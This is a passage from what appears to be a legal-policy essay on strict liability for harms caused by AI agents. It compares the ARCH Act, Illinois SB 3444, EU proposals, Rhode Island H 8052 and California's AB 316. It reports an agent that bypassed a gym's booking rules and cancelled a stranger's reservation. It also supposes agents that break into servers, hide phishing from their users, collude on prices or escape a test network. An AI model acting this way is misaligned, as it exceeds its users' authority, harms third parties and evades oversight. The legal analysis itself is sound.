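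Under the second *Restatement*, the location of an activity could also matter. Storing a large quantity of gasoline in an uninhabited area is not abnormally dangerous, but storing it in the middle of a city can be. Running an agent on a closed test network is somewhat like storing gasoline in an uninhabited area, though a court would have to extend an idea about land to computer networks. It would also have to decide how to treat an agent that escapes the test network.

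### The ARCH Act's definitions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would take the decision away from judges by declaring it abnormally dangerous for a frontier AI developer to develop, train or release a frontier AI model. The plaintiff would not have to prove that the activity is uncommon or that care cannot remove the risk, and Posner's rule about manufacturers would not help the developer. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer, the model and the harm meet the bill's definitions.

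The bill defines a frontier AI developer as a person that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The figure is in square brackets, which in a model bill usually marks a detail for each state to settle. Because the threshold applies to the developer, a company that has trained one model above it is also strictly liable for its small models, if they meet the other conditions. A company that has never had such a run is outside the bill, however capable its model is. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead applies the threshold to the model, as though the bill covered only models above 10^26 operations.

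A frontier AI model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning. Almost any general-purpose chatbot can do that. The model must also have capabilities sufficient to cause catastrophic harm. The bill excludes a model that its developer designed, and someone deployed, exclusively for a single task in a constrained environment, which would spare a system that only sorts parcels. (The drafting has a slip here. The exclusion says that such a model is not a "high-capability AI model", a term that the bill never defines, while the main liability clause uses "frontier AI model". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same.)

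Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of more than $1 billion within twelve months

The deaths and injuries need not come from one event, because a plaintiff can add up those caused by all of one developer's models over any twelve months. A chatbot that contributed to scattered deaths could therefore reach the threshold without acting by itself, although proving that it caused each death would be difficult. The family of the first person to die has no claim under the bill unless 99 more deaths follow within twelve months.

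A developer may also be strictly liable for harms below these thresholds. The clause that declares frontier development abnormally dangerous refers to the state's common law and does not mention catastrophic harm, and another clause preserves all other claims. A plaintiff injured in an accident with ten victims could argue that the legislature has already settled the first step of an ordinary strict-liability claim, which is showing that the activity is abnormally dangerous. The developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose is limited to catastrophes, and the Future of Life Institute's summary supports that reading. A state that wanted strict liability only for catastrophes would do well to say so in the clause itself.

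### What the capability condition adds

Suppose a plaintiff has proved that a model caused a hundred deaths. She must also prove that it had capabilities sufficient to cause harm on that scale, but in most cases she will already have done so by proving that it caused the deaths.

The ARCH Act's wording does not settle whether a court should judge the model alone or with its tools. This could matter if a criminal gang built elaborate software around the model and supplied most of the expertise, because the developer might argue that the model's own capabilities were never sufficient. ControlAI's draft ban has the same difficulty with the word "system". But under the ARCH Act the court at least has an actual accident to examine, whereas under ControlAI's ban a prosecutor would have to prove what a system can do before it has done any damage.

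The condition is more useful to a developer trying to estimate its liability before releasing a model. The developer has to predict whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and a wrong prediction costs it money rather than leading to a prison sentence. Supporters of liability can fairly claim this as an advantage over a ban.

The bill also does not define autonomy. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that it did. If a person uses a model to design a pathogen, approving every step, the developer is as liable as if an agent had done the work alone. The bill therefore gives developers an incentive to make powerful models less dangerous in general, but does not specifically discourage unsupervised action.

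### The exemption for deployers

The ARCH Act exempts almost everyone except frontier developers from its strict liability. The exemption covers companies that use or host a model and those that "wrap" or "orchestrate" it into an agent. They would remain liable under other law, mainly for negligence. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test the underlying model. That is a good reason to hold the developer liable for a model's knowledge of pathogens, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that connects the model to a chemical plant and leaves it running unsupervised.

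The exemption also undermines the argument that strict liability gives firms a reason to supervise their agents. In the earlier example, an unattended agent earned the firm 10 and caused expected harm of 5, while a supervised one earned 7 and caused 1. If the harm is catastrophic and the developer alone pays for it, the deployer compares 10 with 7 and leaves the agent unattended. The developer could restore the incentive by charging customers 5 more for unattended use and 1 more for supervised use, but it would have to define unattended use in its pricing and monitor its customers. It could not just require customers to repay its losses, because the bill voids any contract that requires others to indemnify a frontier developer.

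A company that retrains someone else's model is treated similarly. If it has never had a run above 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer, even if it removed the model's safeguards. The company that published the weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. This puts pressure on the publisher but exempts the company that made the dangerous change from strict liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, a bill about defective AI products, instead holds a deployer that makes a material and substantial change to a product liable as if it were the developer.

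### The same numbers as a shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, used nearly the same thresholds but would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

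A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report and following the protocol before release. It could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. It would have lost protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had merely been careless.

The threshold produces odd results when the harm is close to it. If a model's unsupervised conduct killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the families could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law, whether or not SB 3444 had passed. If one more person died, SB 3444 could have barred all 100 claims, whereas the ARCH Act would make the developer strictly liable for all of them. A developer that qualified for SB 3444's shield would therefore have had a reason to argue that the harm was greater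 than the plaintiffs claimed.

A large accident would have qualified only if the harm involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that had "no meaningful human intervention" and would be a crime if a human did it. In a dispute over an agent, the developer would have tried to show that no human was meaningfully in control, and the victims would have tried to show that one was. The bill thus brought back a definition of autonomy and gave developers a financial interest in arguing that their models met it.

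SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 after a series of missed deadlines (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois legislators also worked on SB 315, a transparency measure that, according to the Daily Herald, applies to models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs.

### European lists and defects

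The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a law that would list high-risk autonomous AI systems. Operators of the listed systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft law defined an autonomous system, roughly, as one that interprets its input and uses pre-determined instructions but can go beyond them. This would have covered nearly every modern AI model, including a chatbot that only answers questions. An autonomous system was high-risk if it had significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what could reasonably be expected. This test was mostly guidance for the Commission, which would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and review it at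 least every six months. Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they had taken care.

The European Parliament foresaw that the list would lag behind the technology. If a system that the Commission had not yet assessed caused repeated incidents with serious harm, its operator would be strictly liable anyway. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. This helps later victims, but an operator could not rely on the list to know which rule applied.

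The proposal focused on deployers. An operator could be the business that controls the risk of running a system and benefits from running it, or the firm that continuously shapes the system's features and provides essential support. In the warehouse case, these are roughly the freight broker and the developer that hosts the model. If the agent were on the list, each would owe the full sum and could recover part of it from the other, according to how much control each had over the risk. Unlike the ARCH Act, this would give the broker a reason to consider whether the agent should work overnight.

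The Commission did not adopt this approach. In 2022 it proposed a milder AI Liability Directive that kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault and causation easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive became law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without fault if its product is defective, meaning it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can find an agent defective because it breaks into strangers' servers, without deciding whether it is autonomous. Of the European approaches, this comes closest to not needing a definition of agency, though a court must still decide how safe an agent should be.

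The directive would not help the warehouse company, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data that they use professionally. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed that defence. The unpredictable failures that Weil has in mind are the most likely to qualify for this defence.

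### Two test cases

Suppose a start-up trains a small model with 10^24 operations for a few million dollars. An unconnected company gives tools, memory and passwords to hundreds of copies of the model and leaves them running. The copies disable a regional power grid, and several people die. In a second case, a large company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and offers it only as a chatbot without tools. Over one year, 100 users die after following its advice.

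| Trigger | Small model with powerful scaffolding | Large model used only for chat |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal-danger test | Possible strict liability for the company running the agents, depending on the description | Probably negligence, since using chatbots is common |
| ARCH Act | No strict liability for anyone | Strict liability for the developer, if the chatbot caused the deaths |
| SB 3444 | No shield, because the model is too small | Probably no shield, because the users acted themselves and no weapon was involved |
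| 2020 European proposal | Strict liability for the operators if the system is listed or has caused repeated serious incidents | Presumed fault, unless the same conditions apply |
| Product Liability Directive | Liability to injured individuals if the product is defective | Liability to injured individuals if the product is defective |

The ARCH Act works worst in the case closest to what its supporters fear from autonomous AI. Its compute threshold measures how much compute a developer used to train a model, but the start-up's model became dangerous when another company gave it tools and left it running. The abnormal-danger test and the European proposal can both cover that company, but only after a judge or an official has described its activity in enough detail to distinguish it from ordinary software use.

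Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations would cover the start-up but still exempt the company that ran the agents. Under the bill as written, liability could also depend on who trained the model. The Future of Life Institute names OpenAI and Meta as examples of the developers it wants to cover. Either company would be strictly liable for the power failure if it had trained the same small model, even though the model and the scaffolding would be no more dangerous.

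## Judging the AI's conduct as if a human had done it

A compute threshold misses a small model that somebody else has connected to dangerous tools. Rhode Island bill H 8052 would have avoided that problem by looking at what the AI system did to the victim. If a person who acted the same way would have committed a tort or a crime, the developer would have had to pay, however carefully it had built the system. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced the bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), in February.

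### The test in H 8052

The plaintiff must show that an AI system's conduct caused the injury, and that the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. This wording stops a developer from comparing its model with a young child, whom tort law holds to a lower standard of care. The plaintiff must also show that the conduct was neither intended nor negligently caused by the user, or by any intermediary that scaffolded the model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) or otherwise modified it. The bill does not apply to defamation.

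A clerk who did what the freight broker's agent did to the warehouse company would probably have committed a computer crime, and would at least have been careless. If the broker had restricted the agent to a list of permitted servers and the accident happened anyway, the broker was not negligent, so under the bill the developer would have to compensate the warehouse company for its loss. If the agent got in because the broker never set up the list, the developer would owe nothing, and the warehouse company would have to sue the broker.

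Under this rule, the developer is liable however careful it was, but only if a human who did what the agent did would have been at fault. Suppose the agent had a legitimate reason to be on the server and deleted a file that the warehouse company had wrongly labelled as a spare copy. If a sensible clerk would have made the same mistake, the developer owes nothing. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would have to pay.

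H 8052 does not define agency. Its definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition mentions that such systems vary in autonomy but sets no minimum, so it includes spam filters. The parties to a lawsuit would not need to argue about whether the system was an agent, but they would argue about whether the user was careless, and autonomy could matter there. If a jury thinks it careless to leave an agent unattended overnight, the broker pays for the damage; otherwise the developer does. A broker that meets the jury's standard pays nothing, so it has no reason to run its agent less unless the developer charges more.

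### What the machine "intended"

Many torts and crimes depend on a mental state. Trespass requires an intention to enter, and fraud requires knowledge that a statement is false. Under H 8052, if a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had the relevant mental state, the court presumes that the AI system had it too. This presumption is rebuttable, but the developer must persuade the jury otherwise and loses on this point if the evidence is evenly balanced. The developer may not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

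That leaves the developer little to prove. It might produce logs showing that someone had tricked the agent into treating the server as the broker's own. But a person fooled in the same way would also have lacked the guilty knowledge, so the presumption would probably not arise.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow, objects in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the presumption makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win. It does, but without it they would have to prove what a neural network intended. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, argued in a letter to the legislature that such systems generate outputs from statistical patterns and have no intent or purpose. It called the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction" (TechNet, 2026). The presumption is a fiction, but a jury can apply it without any theory of machine minds, because jurors only have to decide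 what they would infer if a person had done the same things.

### Two defences that reach too far

A developer has an "absolute defense" under H 8052 if its model met the standard of care that applies to humans who perform the same function. It has another if the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it.

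The two defences add little to a claim under H 8052 itself, because a plaintiff who has proved that the conduct would be negligent in a human has usually proved that it fell below the human standard. But they also apply to liability "under the common law or existing statutes", where they could take away rights that victims already have. Suppose a model that reads medical scans misses a tumour so faint that a competent radiologist would have missed it too. The model would have caught it but for a software fault that the developer knew about and could have fixed cheaply. Today the patient could sue the developer for its own carelessness. Under H 8052 the developer could defeat that claim by showing that its model did as well as a competent human.

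The drafting makes this worse, because both defences apply to a "covered model", which the bill never defines. The term is left over from an earlier version. A court might read it as any AI system or only the largest ones, or might decide that the defences protect nobody.

### The earlier bill and New York's version

Weil helped design S 358, the Senate companion to Carson's 2025 bill, H 5224. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) applied the same human-conduct test to far fewer models. In June 2025, New York legislator Bores introduced a similar bill, A8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

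| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) | New York A8833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and versions derived from them | Any AI system | Those above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Developers | Firms that train such a model or fine-tune one at great expense | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model | Firms that train such a model |
| Who can claim | Non-users | Anyone injured | Non-users |
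| Developer escapes if the user or an intermediary | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it by negligence | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it |
| The two defences block | Strict liability only | All liability | Strict liability only |

The change in the fourth row improves the bill. Under the 2025 wording, a developer could avoid liability by pointing to the user's knowledge that agents sometimes misbehave, even if the user had not been negligent and so owed the victim nothing either. Developers would therefore have paid less as newspapers reported such incidents more often. H 8052 closes this gap by keeping the developer liable when the user foresees trouble and takes reasonable precautions.

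Without a threshold, H 8052 would cover the start-up in the earlier example that trained a small model with 10^24 operations, which the other two bills would not. But it would also treat any firm that fine-tunes a model as a developer. If a large company trains a model, a small company fine-tunes it and neither is negligent, both are apparently strictly liable, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them.

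### A place in a fitness class

The Australian fitness-class incident fits the human-conduct test unusually well. The user, called Andrew in news reports, was running Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, a free scaffolding program. He asked the agent to book fitness classes, and it got around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that this moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to reverse the change, but it could not.

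IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that the relevant Australian offences apply only to a person who knew the access or change was unauthorised. The program is not a person, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class.

H 8052 would fill this gap. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes a message in which the agent told its user that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" and described the cancellation as a test. A human assistant who wrote that would have known that the place belonged to someone else. Calling it a test would not excuse him, because he would still have cancelled a real booking. A jury could therefore presume guilty knowledge.

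Whether Anthropic would have to pay is less certain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. He had only asked whether a move was possible. But he already knew that the agent had got round one of the gym's rules, and IBTimes UK reports that he works for a company that sells AI products. A jury might think that a careful person in his position would have told the agent to keep to the rules. In that case the stranger would have to sue Andrew, and Anthropic would owe nothing under the bill. Anthropic could also owe nothing if the makers of OpenClaw, who supplied the scaffolding, had been careless.

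There is also hardly any injury. H 5224 required the kind of harm that supports a negligence claim, and losing a place on a gym's waiting list probably doesn't qualify. H 8052 refers only to "injuries", so it is unclear whether the lost place would count.

### A wrong medical answer

Suppose a man describes a sudden headache to a general-purpose chatbot, which answers that stress is probably the cause. He actually has a brain haemorrhage, and he dies. A friend who gave him that answer would almost certainly not be liable, but a doctor who gave it might well be negligent.

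H 8052 compares the model with humans who perform the same function, but doesn't explain how a court should identify that function. His family would call the function diagnosis, while the developer would say the chatbot offers general information, as an encyclopaedia does. TechNet rightly objects that general-purpose models have no established human standard of care. The problem is smaller for a product sold as a symptom checker, and for the freight broker's agent, which did a clerk's job. Even if the court chose the doctor's standard, it would have to imagine a doctor who could read typed messages but not examine the patient.

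Under H 5224 or the New York bill, the family could not use the new rule at all, because the man was the user. If a mother had asked about her child's headache, the child would be a non-user and could claim. H 8052 covers both. The developer might argue that the man caused the wrong answer by carelessly leaving out a symptom, though it could not escape merely because he was careless to believe it. (A court might still reduce the award for that.)

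The chatbot in this example answers a question and stops. H 8052 would apply the same test to its developer as to the developer of an agent that has passwords. Like the ARCH Act, it would therefore discourage harmful behaviour in general without specifically discouraging autonomy.

### The arguments in Rhode Island

Supporters presented the bills as a way to close a legal gap. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Senator Victoria Gu described accidents in which a system does something harmful that its user never intended. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this so well that even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims may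 be unable to make anyone pay.

Product liability might not help them. Weil (2025) argued in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* that it applies only to commercial sellers of products, which may leave out free models and those that developers provide as a service. Where product liability does apply, it is often close to negligence in practice.

TechNet replied that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is wrong for any developer that could pay its claims. Its objection about openly published models is stronger. A developer that releases a model for research could be liable for an accident even if it neither knew about nor controlled the deployment, as long as the deployer had been careful. TechNet wanted defences for developers that take reasonable care or follow recognised safety frameworks, but a defence of reasonable care would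 turn strict liability back into negligence.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step, and that deployers often understand the risks of a particular use best. It mentioned a start-up by two Brown University students that uses AI for medical billing. In an earlier letter, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) appears to have used the same start-up as an example, but conceded that the company was too small for H 5224 to cover. H 8052 has no threshold, so it might cover the start-up. PRA Group, which buys unpaid consumer debts, wrote in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that it feared the bill would reach ordinary businesses, and asked legislators to limit it to high-risk uses such as frontier models.

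None of the bills has become law. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025) show that committees recommended holding the two 2025 bills for further study, on 11 February and 18 March respectively. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records the same recommendation for H 8052 on 26 March 2026, and *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) listed it in July among the bills that had failed that session. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows the New York bill's last action as its return to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026.

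### The employer analogy

H 8052 has the same structure as respondeat superior, the rule that employers are liable for their employees' torts. Under that rule, the employer's own care does not matter, but the employee must have done something wrong. Rose (2026), a member of a Rhode Island privacy group, made the comparison in testimony for the bill. He argued that if a company would be liable for a human employee's wrongs, replacing the employee with AI should not let the vendor escape liability.

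The employer analogy supports the human-conduct test better than it supports making the developer pay. The employer is whoever uses the worker's labor and profits from it, which in the warehouse case is the freight broker. The developer is more like the college that trained the clerk. If courts applied employer liability to the fitness class case, Andrew would pay even though he had been careful, because the agent was working for him.

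Weil thinks the law should not hold innocent users liable. That seems fair for a man using an agent to book a gym class, but it is less convincing for a company that runs 500 agents overnight and might run fewer if it had to pay for their wrongs. The Business Coalition's point about deployers leads to the same conclusion, although the coalition did not ask for strict liability for anyone.

Riedl and Desai (2025) suggest in *AI Agents and the Law* that agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, could help courts decide who is liable when an AI agent exceeds the authority its user expressly or implicitly gave it. They also warn against treating AI systems as equivalent to human agents.

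### Acts that no human could perform

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the earliest appointment at a hospital. The agent starts 10,000 copies of itself, and each sends an ordinary request to the hospital's website in the same second. The site fails and patients miss treatment. A person who sent one request would have done nothing wrong, and nobody could send 10,000 by hand in a second. A court could still apply H 8052 by imagining a person who ran a script, since people do overload websites that way. That person would be negligent if he should have foreseen the failure, and might have committed a crime if he intended it.

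Copies of the same model are a harder case. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, expects that they may soon predict each other's reasoning almost perfectly. If two copies set prices for competing shops, they might keep prices high without communicating. Human competitors who guess each other's prices usually break no law, because American price-fixing law requires an agreement. By the human test, the copies would have done nothing wrong either, although no human competitors could guess so well.

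The human standard can also be too low for a machine. A driver needs about a second to react to a child in the road, but a computer could brake much sooner. If a self-driving car brakes only as fast as a careful person would, its developer has an absolute defence under H 8052, even if a small change to the software would have saved the child. One of Weil's main arguments for strict liability is that it rewards safety measures beyond what is reasonable. H 8052 weakens this argument because the reward stops once the machine behaves as well as a careful human.

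O'Keefe uses the name "Fictive Approach" for judging an AI's conduct by asking what a human would have been guilty of for doing the same thing. He grants that the approach is easy to introduce and matches the way people talk. Lawyers already do something similar when they discuss whether a king who cannot be prosecuted acted lawfully. But he expects the comparison to fail as agents become less like people, and it cannot accommodate laws written specifically for AI. If a statute forbade AI agents to copy themselves without permission, no human could break it, so a court could not find an agent at fault by imagining a human in its place.

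He prefers what he calls the "Actual Approach", under which AI agents would owe legal duties of their own without necessarily having rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders from their users, and compares giving agents legal duties to the invention of the corporation. An agent that owed duties could commit a tort itself, so courts could apply employer liability without imagining a human employee in its place. An agent without rights could not own anything, so somebody else would still have to pay the damages.

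Imposing legal duties on AI agents would also not settle how a careful agent behaves. A judge would still need a standard for the 10,000 requests, though a legislature could write one for machines, such as a limit on how many copies may contact the same website at once. The legislature would first have to define AI agents to establish which software owes the duties. H 8052 can leave that open because its imaginary human can stand in for a spam filter as easily as for an agent.

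## Causation and scope of liability when an agent acts

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove factual causation and that the harm falls within the scope of liability.

Factual causation is fairly simple when one firm runs all the agents. If the freight broker has 500 copies of its agent working and one of them wipes a stranger's database, the database's owner need not find out which one did it. The owner has a harder case if agents from two unconnected firms were on the server and the logs do not show which one did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. California's supreme court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. A court might not extend that rule to two firms that were both careful.

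Scope of liability is harder to settle than causation, because an agent chooses how to pursue a goal and may do something nobody at the firm expected.

### The mink and the thieves

Two cases about explosives show how courts set the limit of strict liability. In one, *Foster v. Preston Mill*, the Preston Mill Company was blasting a logging road a little over two miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch in May 1951, when mink have young and are easily frightened. After the ranch manager told the company that the mothers were killing their kittens, it used smaller charges but kept blasting, and Foster sued for the kittens that died after this warning. The trial judge held the company strictly liable because it now knew what its blasting would do, and awarded Foster $1,953.68.

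In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954), the Washington Supreme Court reversed an award against a company whose blasting had frightened mink. It held that frightening mink is not among the risks that make blasting exceptionally dangerous. It added that the shaking was mild at the mink's distance from the blasting, and blamed the loss on the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink". The company was not strictly liable even though it had known what would happen, so foreseeability alone does not bring a harm within strict liability.

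The Washington judges also mentioned *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation* (1942), in which a Utah court rejected a similar claim because the mother mink's own act broke the chain of causation. A firm that runs AI agents could try the same argument. The broker only asked for delivery records, and the agent's decision to log in to a stranger's server came between that request and the damage.

The Supreme Court of Alaska rejected a stronger version of this argument in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). In December 1973, four thieves broke into an explosives store outside Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The companies responsible for the store argued that a deliberate crime by strangers should relieve them of liability. The court held that an intervening act relieves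 a defendant of liability only if, looking back, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that people had broken into their stores at least six times before. Storing explosives is also dangerous precisely because they might explode, and the judges thought that requiring the details to be foreseeable too would defeat the purpose of strict liability.

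If four criminals who made their own decision did not break the chain of causation, it is hard to see why a firm's own software should. The agent's decision is plainly part of the risk if courts hold firms strictly liable *because* agents choose their own steps. But a court can say so only once it has settled on that reason for the rule.

### Naming the danger

The Alaska court imposed strict liability without weighing the six factors in the second *Restatement*, because more than a century of decisions had already made people who store or use explosives strictly liable, and the danger of explosives is well known. One judge would have applied the six factors and reached the same result. Courts have no comparable history of decisions on AI agents.

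A judge who decided to hold the broker strictly liable could name the danger in at least two ways. One is that the agent acts without anyone's approval, and the other is that it is able to break into computers. The choice determines which accidents the rule covers:

| Accident | Danger named as acting without approval | Danger named as ability to break in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an old password, enters a stranger's server and overwrites a database | Covered | Covered |
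| The agent has permission to be on the server but deletes the wrong files | Covered | Not covered |
| An employee tells the agent to break into the server and approves each step | Not covered | Covered |
| The computers running the agent overheat and set fire to the building next door | Not covered | Not covered |

Like the mink, the fire is a real consequence of the activity but is unrelated to what makes the activity special. The two accidents in the middle of the table are the difficult cases. To extend strict liability to the deleted files, the judge would have to make autonomy, which no legislature has defined, part of the legal rule.

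Supporters of strict liability can reasonably reply that a court, unlike a prosecutor enforcing a ban, only has to classify one accident that has already happened. The Washington court decided whether dead mink were the kind of harm the rule covers without defining blasting or saying how much explosive makes it dangerous. Similarly, if an agent overwrote a database at night with nobody watching, a court could find that the damage came from a lack of supervision, and it would not have to say how much supervision is enough.

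That is right for most accidents, but not when the parties disagree about the supervision. Suppose the broker's night clerk approved a batch of 40 actions without reading them, and the login was one of the 40. The broker would say that a person approved the login, and the warehouse company would say that the approval was worthless. The court would then have to decide how much human control counts, which is the question ControlAI's draft ban is meant to settle. If such approvals kept a case out of strict liability, firms would have a reason to collect them. A judge could avoid the problem by defining the danger as software that changes other people's data, but that definition would also cover an ordinary script with a bug.

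### California's rule about autonomy

California has dealt with part of this by statute. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (better known by its bill number, AB 316) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the argument about the mother mink, at least in its simple form.

The section does not define "autonomously", and its definition of AI is broad enough to include a spam filter. This matters less than it would in a ban, because the section only removes a defense and does not require the plaintiff to prove that the system was autonomous.

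Defendants had hardly ever used this defence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which it had succeeded and cited one in which it had failed. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

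TechNet argued that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI and removed arguments about foreseeability and user error. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), disagreed about strict liability. A plaintiff must still prove every part of an existing claim, including, in a negligence case, that somebody was careless. The Senate addressed TechNet's objection about foreseeability in September 2025 by adding a clause that lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

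The added clause weakens one purpose of the bill. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had expected defendants to argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, a contention it said the bill "seeks to foreclose", but the final text seems to allow that argument. The broker cannot argue that the agent, rather than the broker, caused the damage, but it can argue that nobody could have expected an agent assigned to fill in delivery records to break into a server. Both arguments would rest on much the same logs and expert witnesses, so a judge would have to tell jurors that they may consider the agent's unpredictability for the second argument but not the first. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

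The committee's staff also wondered whether the owner of a "rogue" AI would use the argument that employers use to avoid liability for what employees do outside their job. Section 1714.46 probably bars this argument if it amounts to saying that the agent acted by itself. The owner can still present evidence that someone else took control of the agent.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026), a bill almost identical to the California section, is worded slightly better. The California section treats evidence about causation as part of an "affirmative defense", which the defendant must normally prove, even though the plaintiff has to prove causation. The Vermont bill lists such evidence separately.

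### Foreseeability and the duty of care

In a negligence case, judges in many states consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. A judge who thinks that nobody could have foreseen an agent's break-in may therefore dismiss the claim before a jury hears any evidence. If the case reaches them, jurors consider foreseeability again when they decide whether the defendant was careless and how far its liability extends.

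Under the third *Restatement*, judges would decide whether a duty exists for whole categories of cases, and the foreseeability of a particular accident would bear on carelessness and scope of liability instead. W. Jonathan Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* (2005) discusses this change, which Iowa's supreme court adopted in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). In that case, a storm had blown parts of a dismantled trampoline from a couple's garden onto a road, and a driver was hurt after swerving to avoid them. The court sent the case back for trial so that a jury could decide whether a careful couple would have expected that to happen.

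In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a case about a lorry driver who had stopped beside a motorway for a snack, California's supreme court held that judges deciding whether a duty exists should consider foreseeability only for a broad category of conduct. A judge could therefore rule that a firm that lets AI agents use the internet owes reasonable care to the owners of the computers those agents can reach. A jury would then decide whether the firm should have expected a particular break-in by its agent.

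A judge still has to describe a category, but the description can be rough. If it covers a spam filter, the filter's maker owes the reasonable care that it almost certainly owed anyway. Under strict liability, the maker would also have to pay for accidents that it could not reasonably have prevented. The approach mainly disadvantages defendants, who lose a chance to end a case early. Ball would dislike this because more disputes about AI would reach the inexpert jurors he worries about.

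### Developer, modifier, deployer and user

Section 1714.46 treats those who develop, modify and use AI alike, and leaves the division of liability among them to other law. Suppose the broker's agent runs on a model that a second company fine-tuned, and the warehouse company loses $400,000. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 10% to the company that fine-tuned the model, 50% to the broker and 20% to the warehouse company, which never cancelled the old password. The warehouse company's award therefore falls to $320,000.

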